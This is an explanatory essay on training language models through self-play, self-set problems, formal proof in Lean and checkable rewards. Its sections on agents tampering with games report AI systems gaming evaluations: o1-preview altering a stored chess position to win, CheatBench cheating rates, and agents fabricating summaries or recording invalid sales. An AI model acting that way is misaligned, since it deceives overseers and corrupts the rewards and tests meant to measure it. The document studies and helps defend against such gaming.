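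The most direct way to give a language model an opponent is to have it play zero-sum games. SPIRAL uses three games chosen by people: noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker, and a negotiation game. One model plays both sides, and ordinary software determines the winner.

The poker training was meant to improve reasoning in general. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had not been trained as an assistant, improved from 34.0 to 44.5 on average across eight tests, mostly of mathematics and science. Imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its average only to 39.7. But a model that had already been trained on reasoning problems gained just 1.4 points, from 60.4 to 61.8, so much of the larger gain may come from skills that other training would also have brought out. Liu and colleagues stopped after 400 steps, a length they chose by checking when training converged, so the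 results don't show that further play would keep helping.

A model soon has little new to learn from playing three games. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 more. Fixed code handles the rewards and the hidden information, so the model that writes a game can't change either. A second model then programs the same game from its written rules, and the researchers discard the game if the two versions ever produce different results.

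Their main model, also Qwen3-4B-Base, first learned to imitate games that a larger model had played against itself, which raised its average on 13 tests from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play then raised it to 64.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating a stronger model, which the best available model cannot do. Across the four models tested, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

In the imitation stage, the variety of games mattered more than the number of recorded games. Increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23, with the number of recorded games held constant, raised the average score from 59.1 to 63.5. With all 29 families, scores stopped rising after about 1,000 recorded games.

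### Language models that set their own problems

A model can also set problems for itself to solve. This resembles self-play, but the zero-sum argument doesn't apply. A chess player can't win by setting the opponent an impossible task, because both play by the same rules from nearly equal positions. A problem-setter rewarded whenever the solver failed could set impossible problems.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) deals with this through the reward. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model then works out one of the three from the other two, and Python checks its answer. If the model succeeds in a share s of its attempts at a problem, the reward for writing that problem is 1 − s, except that it is zero if every attempt fails. The reward is therefore zero both for problems the model always solves and for those it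 never solves. A problem solved in two attempts out of eight gives a reward of 0.75, and one solved in seven gives 0.125.

A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on a combined average of coding and mathematics tests. Its final score was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems from people. Zhao and colleagues call the method "zero data", although the model had already learned from much human text and code. Larger models gained more. On tasks like those in training, the 3-billion-parameter version seemed to level off after about 200 steps, while the two larger ones kept improving.

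Python can't check most questions, so some systems, such as Agent0, treat the solver's most common answer as correct (*Learning What to Practice*, 2026). The model can then become confident of wrong answers and be unable to detect the error by itself, a problem *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) calls "self-consistent illusions". If 12 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, each of the 12 earns 0.75 for agreement, while a correct answer earns at most 0.25.

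In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this on problems like those in Absolute Zero. Before training, their model predicted a program's output correctly about 14% of the time. They varied the reward and whether a filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice.

| Solver's reward | With filter | Without filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching the true output | 71% | under 1% |
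| Agreeing with its other attempts | 67% | under 1% |

Without the filter, the model rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer every time. The model rewarded for giving the true output also failed, because its practice problems filled up with programs whose output varied from run to run, so they had no stable right answer. With the filter, even the model rewarded for agreement did surprisingly well. This is encouraging, but the filter only works on problems a computer can run, and the experiment used one small model. Progress also stalled with the filter on, and late in one run fewer than 1% of the proposed problems were usable.

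In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied why such methods level off. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model, the solver, about 3,300 theorems to prove, and a proof checker verified its proofs. For each theorem still unproved, a copy of the model wrote an easier, related one. In long runs, the copy learned to earn its reward with needlessly complicated statements. More than 80% of them eventually had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original theorems. The solver could prove many of these statements, but they did little to help it prove the original theorems. A copy that didn't learn worked even less well, because the solver soon mastered everything it wrote.

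The researchers therefore added a third copy, the Guide, which scores each new problem for relevance and clarity. With the Guide, the small model eventually proved more of the theorems than a model almost 100 times its size did in four attempts at each. Learning still slowed down, and a curve fitted to the results levels off at 67.1% of the theorems, compared with 65.5% without the Guide. These fitted limits are uncertain by about a percentage point.

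The Guide also reintroduced human judgment. Bailey and colleagues wrote its instructions after reading the problems generated in a long trial run and noting what was wrong with them. Their taste influenced what the model practised on, but the proof checker alone determined whether a proof was correct.

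## Agents that can tamper with the game

AlphaZero gave every illegal move a probability of zero, so it could score a win only by winning the game. But when a language-model agent plays chess by issuing commands to a computer, the board is a file, and programs play the opponent and record the result. If the agent can change any of these, or get moves from a stronger chess program, it can get a recorded win without playing well.

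Suppose an agent wins 20% of the games it plays honestly. Before training, it tampers with the result in 1% of games, which always works. By the formula used earlier for the approval-trained player, training multiplies the odds of tampering by e^(0.8s), where s is the strength of the training and 0.8 is the difference between the two chances of a recorded win. At s = 5, the agent tampers in 36% of games and its recorded win rate is 48%. At s = 10, both figures are 97%. The agent's chess hasn't improved at all in this example, though real training would probably improve it as well. AlphaZero was safe from this because its illegal moves had a probability of zero, which no multiplier could raise.

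### Stockfish as an opponent and as a file

In early 2025, the research group Palisade Research had seven language models play against Stockfish. The researchers told the models to win, gave them the black pieces and had them enter moves through a command line (Morris, 2025, *Sore loser*). Stockfish is far stronger than any of these models, so they had almost no chance of winning honestly.

TIME reports that the researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of them and DeepSeek R1 in 11%. None of the other five models did so without hints from the researchers. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of its trials. In one game it was losing, it wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", and then altered the stored position so that Stockfish resigned.

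Palisade tested finished models rather than training them. If someone had trained o1-preview on the results of these games, about six in every hundred would have been wins. Probably all of those wins would have come from tampering, so it would have learned no chess from the win signal.

The percentages are approximate because developers can change a model without telling its users. Palisade found higher rates for o1-preview in preliminary tests but left those results out of the final figures after the rates dropped. R1 also had less reasoning time than o1-preview because of heavy demand.

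### Games that an agent could win honestly

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on ten kinds of task, including board games. It used 30 chess positions and 20 Go positions, all favourable to the agent. The opponent was Stockfish or KataGo, but the instructions presented it as another model's agent. The agent had an hour and could restart the game six times. It could read and change files and send requests to other programs, but it couldn't run commands or browse the web.

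The instructions described a tournament meant to evaluate playing ability. They encouraged the agent to explore the files, where it could find a way to get moves from a chess or Go engine, and they didn't forbid using one. The agent counted as cheating if it tried to get help from an engine or alter the game, even if the attempt failed, but not if it only looked around.

| Agent | Cheating in board games | Average over all ten kinds of task |
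| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at chess or Go but cheated in nearly every episode of several other tasks, so good behaviour in games is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

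Cheating rates depend on both the model and the software that connects it to its tools. When the researchers replaced each developer's own software with a general-purpose alternative, cheating in board games rose from 50% to 94% for Muse Spark 1.3 and from 0% to 26% for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model than the one in the table. It fell by more than half for Kimi K3.

### Were the instructions ambiguous?

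Critics of the Palisade experiment objected that changing a chess file isn't always cheating. A programmer might do it to check that Stockfish resigns when it should. If an agent is told to win, has full access to a computer and has no realistic chance of winning by playing, it might reasonably conclude that its task is to find another way. Defenders of the experiment replied that the rules of chess are well known and that most of the models didn't tamper. But an agent can know the rules and still not know whether its task is to play chess or to find a way past a chess program.

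Phan and colleagues tested how wording affects cheating on a different chess task, taken from an evaluation by Goodhart Labs. In the original instructions, the evaluators said they wanted to measure the agent's ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". When the researchers changed this one sentence to say "chess ability with other players" instead, cheating fell from 90% to 15% for GPT-6 Astra and from 30% to 0% for Claude Fable 5.1.

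Each figure comes from only 20 games, but luck is unlikely to explain the drops. If the wording made no difference, even Fable's results would split this unevenly only about 2% of the time. So the critics were right that wording can account for much of the cheating in such tests. It is less clear that the agents cheated because they were confused about the rules. Both versions told the agent that its ability to play chess was being evaluated, but only the original asked for something no agent could do by its own play. The agents may have understood what the evaluators wanted and cheated because honest play looked hopeless.

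The researchers also tried adding a short reminder to the instructions for all ten kinds of task. The table shows the average cheating score.

| Agent | No reminder | "Submit your own work" | "Don't cheat!" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

Ambiguity could explain most of GPT-6 Astra's cheating, but not most of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. In chess, Gemini still cheated in 87% of games after being told not to. Even the large drops in cheating may have another explanation, since a reminder not to cheat also suggests that someone is checking. In at least one case, the agent plainly wasn't confused. During a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, then opened it in the next step.

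The dispute over whether the agent misunderstood the instructions or ignored them matters for how far we can trust a model, but much less for the win signal. A reward calculated from the recorded result is the same in both cases, so training would reinforce the tampering.

### The effect of reinforcement learning

*Specification gaming* means scoring well in a way the task's designers didn't intend. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) measured it in eight settings, none of them a board game. In one, a customer-service agent could withhold the link for rating its work from angry customers. In another, an agent asked to summarise several articles found that one file was empty and could make up a summary for it. Every leading model they tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did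 so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

To see whether reinforcement learning was responsible, the researchers compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first to reason, partly with rewards for checkable answers in mathematics and coding. The second model gamed its tasks more often in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. An increase in that range would raise a rate of 10% to between 13% and 27%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others.

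This is better evidence about training than the Palisade results, in which two other OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, never cheated. It still doesn't show why the rate rose. Training may have rewarded similar exploits or taught a style of reasoning that makes exploits easier to find. Some of the original models also struggled to get far enough in the more complicated tasks to exploit them.

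Longer reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models in this comparison gamed their tasks more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed their tasks at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot.

### What it takes to seal a task

Karpathy's remark that the reward in Go can't be gamed is true of Go as AlphaGo played it. The win signal was a number that depended on the recorded result, and the setting protected it because a player could affect that record only by making legal moves. Even in such a setting, an adversary used legal moves to get KataGo to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules.

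Developers can easily prevent a language model from tampering with a chess game. They can show the model the position as text, accept only a move in reply, and use a separate program to check the move and record the result. This setup meets the condition of closed rules almost as well as AlphaZero's did, but only because the model has no access to the computer that runs the game.

Most useful agent work needs that access. An agent can't repair a program without changing files and running code, and NIST's *Background*, from the US standards agency, points out that running code opens up many unintended ways to complete a task. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators have implemented it. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests several ways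 to narrow the gap:

- Limit access to the internet, where the answer may be available.
- Prevent the agent from changing the files that determine its score.
- Remove old versions and other leftovers that reveal the solution.
- Add checks that the agent doesn't know about.
- State the rules precisely, and review the record of what the agent did.

These measures were written for tests, but training on the same kinds of task needs similar protection. In the last measure, NIST suggests that where rule-breaking is common, a language model could judge each attempt and mark violations as failures. Used in training, this would partly undo the advantage of a win signal, because the reward would depend on a judge's opinion of the agent's actions as well as on the result.

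Sealing off a task also makes it less like real work. NIST now runs its coding tests offline, but says that some tasks need full internet access or are only realistic with it. Agents in its tests mostly used the internet for legitimate purposes such as installing software. Rules can also be too strict. One NIST test told agents not to look up more information about a software flaw, which also ruled out reading the program's source code, something human researchers often do.

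Developers can't easily tell when they have closed every loophole. Even proof checkers, which have a much simpler job, have had flaws. On four CheatBench tasks, none of them a board game, newer models found more of the planted loopholes than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and were more likely to use the ones they found. A task that seemed secure when one model attempted it may therefore not be secure against its successor. This trend may not be general, though. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model tested tried to cheat, sometimes against explicit rules, with no clear trend by capability.

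Some gaming doesn't involve tampering with the computer. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, an agent has to reach a sales quota by recording confirmed sales, but there aren't enough valid ones. It can reach the quota by recording an invalid sale, such as one that belongs to a colleague, with the same tool it uses for valid ones. Protecting the sales records from unauthorised changes wouldn't prevent this, because the agent is authorised to add to them. A program can check whether a chess move is legal from the position and the history of the game, but to check whether a sale is valid, it would need information about what the customer agreed to and who made the sale.

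## Formal proof as the nearest match to a board game

Few tasks outside games have rules complete enough for a computer to judge every step. Mathematics does when it is written in a language that a computer can check. A *proof assistant* is software that checks proofs written in such a language, and *formalising* means translating ordinary mathematics into that language. The proof assistant Lean dates from 2013, and according to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), mathematicians have adopted it more widely than any other.

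### A proof as a sequence of moves

In Lean, the statement is the starting position and the steps of the proof are the moves. Here is a complete proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m)
    (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) : ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  use m + n
  omega
```

The first two lines are the statement. ℕ stands for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and ∃ means "there is", so `ha` is the assumption that a is twice some number m. The last four lines are the moves, which Lean users call *tactics*.

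| Move | Known facts | Still to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | a and b are each twice some number | a + b is twice some number |
| `obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha` | a = 2m | the same |
| `obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb` | a = 2m, b = 2n | the same |
| `use m + n` | the same | a + b = 2(m + n) |
| `omega` | the same | nothing |

The third move names the number whose double is a + b, and `omega` is an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic.

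A legal move can still lose. If the third move were `use m`, Lean would accept it without warning, but the prover would then have to show that a + b = 2m, which is false unless b is 0.

When nothing is left to prove, Lean passes the assembled proof to its *kernel*, the small core of the program that accepts or rejects proofs. Tactics such as `omega` can run a lot of complicated code, but the kernel checks the proofs they produce, so a bug in a tactic should lead to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem.

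Lean works out the exact proof state after every step, as the rules of a board game determine the position after every move. Whether Lean accepts the finished proof doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the steps.

### How AlphaProof learned

DeepMind built AlphaProof to play this game. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as inspired by AlphaZero. Several of these researchers, including David Silver, had worked on the Go programs.

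AlphaProof, like the first AlphaGo, started from human work. After general training on text, its 3-billion-parameter network learned from about 300,000 examples in Lean's mathematical library, each pairing a position in a proof with the tactic used there. These examples still made up a tenth of the training data during reinforcement learning.

The system also needed problems to practise on, so DeepMind trained a version of its language model Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a total of 80 million formal statements. DeepMind had earlier described starting with about a million informal problems. If both figures describe the same collection, the model produced about 80 formal versions of each problem on average.

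Many of those translations were probably wrong, but a wrong translation can still be useful practice. If the resulting statement is false, AlphaProof can try to disprove it, and the kernel can check that proof too. During the main training, AlphaProof spent half its attempts trying to disprove statements.

Each attempt was a tree search. At every position, the network generated six tactics and estimated the position's value, and Lean computed what remained to be proved after each tactic. When the search found a proof that Lean verified, training made the network more likely to generate the steps in that proof. The improved network then guided later searches, as in AlphaZero.

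For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept learning after this training had finished. It generated millions of variants of the problem and trained on those. If the problem is to prove that the square of an odd number always leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8, a useful variant might be to prove the same result with 4 in place of 8, which is easier. AlphaZero's network, by contrast, stayed fixed during a match.

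The supplement to Hubert and colleagues' paper gives the share of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems that AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computing. A chip-day is one day of computing on one of Google's specialised chips.

| Computing per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 chip-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 chip-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
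| 50 chip-days, with variants | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 chip-days, with variants | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The last row uses 360,000 times as much computing as the first. The table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from practising on variants, because the third row also uses 100 times as much computing as the second.

### From the Olympiad to research

AlphaProof attempted the 2024 Olympiad together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

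The systems worked under different conditions from the contestants. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. The result showed that this kind of training could reach a medal-winning score, though not at human speed.

By 2026, formal proof had moved well beyond school competitions. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, says that the pass rates reported for provers on two standard tests, one of them based on the Putnam university competition, would suggest formal reasoning is nearly solved, but it then questions those rates. OpenAI formulated its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, fully in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

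### Where proving differs from Go

Theorem proving has no opponent whose strength rises with the prover's, so AlphaProof's designers had to write rules for choosing problems of suitable difficulty. Problems classed as "interesting" had a selection weight of 1, undecided ones 0.1, fully proved ones 0.001 and disproved ones 0. The search budget began at 250 simulations and grew by 17% after each failure, reaching about 1,200 after ten failures and the limit of 16,000 after 27.

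Trying to disprove statements doesn't supply the missing opponent. If a statement is true, the side trying to disprove it should never win, however strong it becomes, so wins and losses wouldn't stay nearly balanced as they do in self-play. The closest thing to an opponent appears within a proof, where some tactics split a goal into several. The prover has to prove all of them, much as a chess player needs an answer to every reply the opponent could make.

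The choice of moves is also unlimited. AlphaGo Zero's network gave a probability to each of 362 moves, but a Lean tactic can contain any expression the prover cares to write. One of AlphaProof's shortest proofs shows how much this matters. The problem, from the 2020 Olympiad, takes four positive numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d that add up to 1, and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1

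AlphaProof needed only two moves. It first applied a known inequality about averages, with the four numbers as both the values and the weights, to show that the product of powers is at most a² + b² + c² + d². It then called an automatic procedure for inequalities, with the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a as hints. The rules of Lean give no reason to choose those four expressions over any others. A proof search can miss the winning move because the network never writes it, whereas a long enough search in Go will eventually try every legal move.

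Lean gives no credit for a nearly correct proof. An Olympiad problem is worth seven points, and a contestant who has the main idea but overlooks a case may earn several of them. DeepMind's 28 points came from four perfect scores and two zeros. Even random play produces a winner in Go, but a random sequence of tactics almost never proves a difficult theorem, and running out of time doesn't show that the theorem is false. The human examples and the easier problems are therefore far more important than they would be in Go.

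Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but somebody has to choose what a prover tries to prove. A computer can generate endless true statements, such as 2 + 2 = 4, but most of them teach nothing. AlphaProof's training problems were based on problems written in ordinary language, so human choices influenced what it practised. The small prover that Bailey and colleagues trained had more freedom, but the copy of it that generated statements to prove made them needlessly complicated, which shows how far automatically generated problems can drift from useful ones.

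### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement has the intended meaning. Lean's arithmetic rules can change the meaning. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The claim "if x − 3 = 0, then x = 3" is therefore false for natural numbers, because x could also be 0, 1 or 2. Division by zero also gives 0 instead of an error.

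Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such errors in five widely used sets of Lean problems. They give these examples, among others:

| Intended problem | Error in the Lean version | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A theorem about a finite-dimensional space | It leaves out "finite-dimensional" | The theorem lacks a condition it needs |
| Prove an inequality and say when the two sides are equal | It leaves out the question about equality | The problem is easier |
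| A pattern repeats every N steps and no sooner | "No sooner" rules out repeating every 0 steps, which every pattern does | No pattern fits, so any conclusion follows |

Their automatic checks produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of the five sets, which contain 10,318 problems in all. In 398 cases, a computer could certify an error, for example by finding numbers for which the supposed theorem fails. The other findings are warnings that a person would have to examine, such as a division with no condition that the divisor isn't zero.

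These totals are not error rates, because several of the versions are copies or revisions of the same set, so one error can count more than once. More than half of the certified cases (208) come from ProverBench, a set of 325 problems, and nearly all of those cases involve assuming something without proof. The checks can also miss errors, since a program can't generally detect that a translation has left out a condition. The audit is still good evidence that defects are common enough to affect results.

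Defects in formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two provers had solved none of them before the corrections. Afterwards, one solved three and the other solved two. In another set, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the provers' pass rates.

The ProofGate audit by Yang and colleagues checks whether a proof is valid separately from whether its formal statement matches the informal one. It examined 635 published proofs from two provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. All of them passed Lean's proof-checking kernel, although 11 used a shortcut that also requires trusting Lean's compiler. But an automated comparison of the formal and informal statements flagged 15.2% of the DeepSeek items on one test as mismatched. That comparison can make mistakes, though its figure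 was close to the rate experts had found in related work. A third prover's "released proofs" contained only the test's own statements, with a placeholder for each proof.

Machine translation can do much worse when nobody reviews it. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), a single annotator examined 45 of the 314 statements that a system had proved. Weighted to represent the whole collection, the sample suggests that only about 43% were faithful to the original problems, though it is too small for a precise estimate. One problem had the answer 129, but its Lean version was only the statement that some number greater than 125 equals 129, which is true and easy to prove but has nothing to do with the problem.

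Better provers can expose these errors by exploiting them. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and volunteers have been translating them into Lean. People noticed that the Lean version of Problem 124 was weaker than the question Erdős had intended only after an AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of it. Under a win signal, that proof would earn the same reward as a solution to the real problem.

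The remedy is for people to read the statements, which is much less work than reading the proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release in which a reader can check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. The reader also has to check any new definitions those statements use. It is easy to leave this work to another machine, and the review status in that release was "agent-reviewed". *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes another problem, which is that a project can pass Lean's checks even though its main theorem depends on an unproved placeholder elsewhere.

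So formal proof still relies on human judgment about what counts as success. People have to make that judgment for every new statement, whereas in Go they made it once, when they agreed on the rules.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The kernel can also be wrong about whether a proof is valid. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

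On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no unproved placeholders, but the kernel accepted it only because of a bug. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true, and reported the problem. The developers had a fix one hour after the report and released a corrected version of Lean the same day, according to a postmortem by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

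Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same bug could have produced an equally acceptable proof that the conjecture is true. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the kernel could have accepted any theorem, even when people used comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs. However, only a program running inside Lean could reach the bug. A prover restricted to ordinary proof steps couldn't have exploited it, because Lean's ordinary checks would have caught the error before it got to the kernel.

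The Lean release notes of 10 August 2026 list the Collatz bug among five repaired problems that could have let the kernel accept a false theorem. Patrick Hulin found another of the five with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean announced its repair on 22 July, six days before the Collatz fix. Two of the five affected people who used comparator. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found such bugs in many proof assistants.

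Bugs in the code outside the kernel also matter if the software that counts successes relies on that code. Before version 4.20.0, Lean could report that a step had succeeded when no theorem had passed the usual kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this problem in at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed a nonsensical proof of that theorem that appeared to pass because of a flaw in how Lean handled text.

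### More than one referee

People don't have to trust a single Lean kernel, because anyone can write another program to check the same proof. Lean (2026) lists at least four kernels, and its developers run a public site where people can submit more. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug, and the disagreement helps developers find it. *Lean4Lean* (2024) also tries to prove mathematically that a kernel is correct, and this work has already uncovered one bug. A panel of human raters has no comparable way to find and permanently remove an error that its members share.

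The Collatz case also shows the limits of this protection. The best-known outside checker, nanoda, didn't have the official kernel's bug. But a week-old version of nanoda accepted the false disproof because of an unrelated bug that its developers had only just fixed. De Moura argues that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that people must keep both programs up to date. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

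Some checkers are also less independent than they look. Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel because the relevant part of its design was copied from that kernel. Lean's page about Lean4Lean describes it as "not really an independent implementation".

Even truly independent checkers provide less protection against a prover trained to satisfy them. If two checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in a thousand, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept about one randomly chosen bad proof in a million. But a prover trained on their joint verdict doesn't produce proofs at random. If it finds a bad proof that both accept, training makes similar proofs more likely, just as training would reinforce tampering with a chess file.

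A formal proof has an advantage over most other results because it leaves a complete record. After developers fix a bug in a kernel, anyone can run old proofs through the new version and discard those that fail. That is enough to correct a published theorem, but if a model has already been rewarded for false proofs in training, the developers would have to go back to a version from before it found the bug.

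## Language models trained on checkable answers

Most language-model training on checkable answers uses a simpler check than Lean's kernel, such as an answer key or a set of tests. Researchers call this kind of training *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The best-known early example came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero recalls AlphaGo Zero in both its name and the reasoning behind its training. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek explains that it skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions because human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explored. DeepSeek rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers, but otherwise left the form of the reasoning open.

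Each training step had four parts.

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
2. A program scored every answer by fixed rules.
3. The training procedure compared each answer's reward with the rewards of the other 15 answers to the same question.
4. It made the better answers in each group more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in part 3 gives answer i a number called its *advantage*:

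A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the answer's reward, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is right, it gets +3.87. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that question.

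Training then adjusts the model to raise the average, over the group, of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL

The ratio ρ_i is the model's current probability of writing answer i divided by its probability when it wrote that answer. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε were 0.2, making a right answer more than 1.2 times as likely as before would not raise the formula's value any further, which keeps one lucky answer from changing the model too much. The last term penalises drifting from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over the run.

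The group's average partly replaces AlphaGo Zero's value estimate, because it shows how well the model usually does on that question. But there is no tree search, so the model learns only from complete answers it happened to write.

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised it to 86.7%. Both scores were above the average human competitor's. The model's answers also grew longer, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches without being shown how. Later models have gone much further. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results showed that a model could learn to reason well without imitating people's worked solutions, but not that it could surpass human judgment, since people had written the questions and already knew the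 answers.

The main difference from AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves, is that DeepSeek-R1-Zero began as a model already trained on a huge amount of human text. Before its training on checkable answers started, the model got 15.6% of AIME problems right. Random guessing would get about 0.1%, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that starting from human text both makes the training possible and limits it. There are so many more possible texts than possible Go moves that a model starting from random text would almost never earn a reward. But a model that starts from human text mostly writes answers like those it has read. When it departs from them, it usually produces nonsense, which training then discourages.

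### Solving more problems or solving them more reliably

AlphaGo Zero's training gave it abilities that its starting network lacked. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does the same for language models, or only makes them do reliably what they could already do occasionally.

The usual test is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In a hypothetical example, training makes a model much better at problem A, but the model no longer solves problem B.

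| | A, one attempt | B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

In practice p is unknown, so researchers collect n answers, count the number c that are right, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 2 right answers out of 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

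Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
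| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

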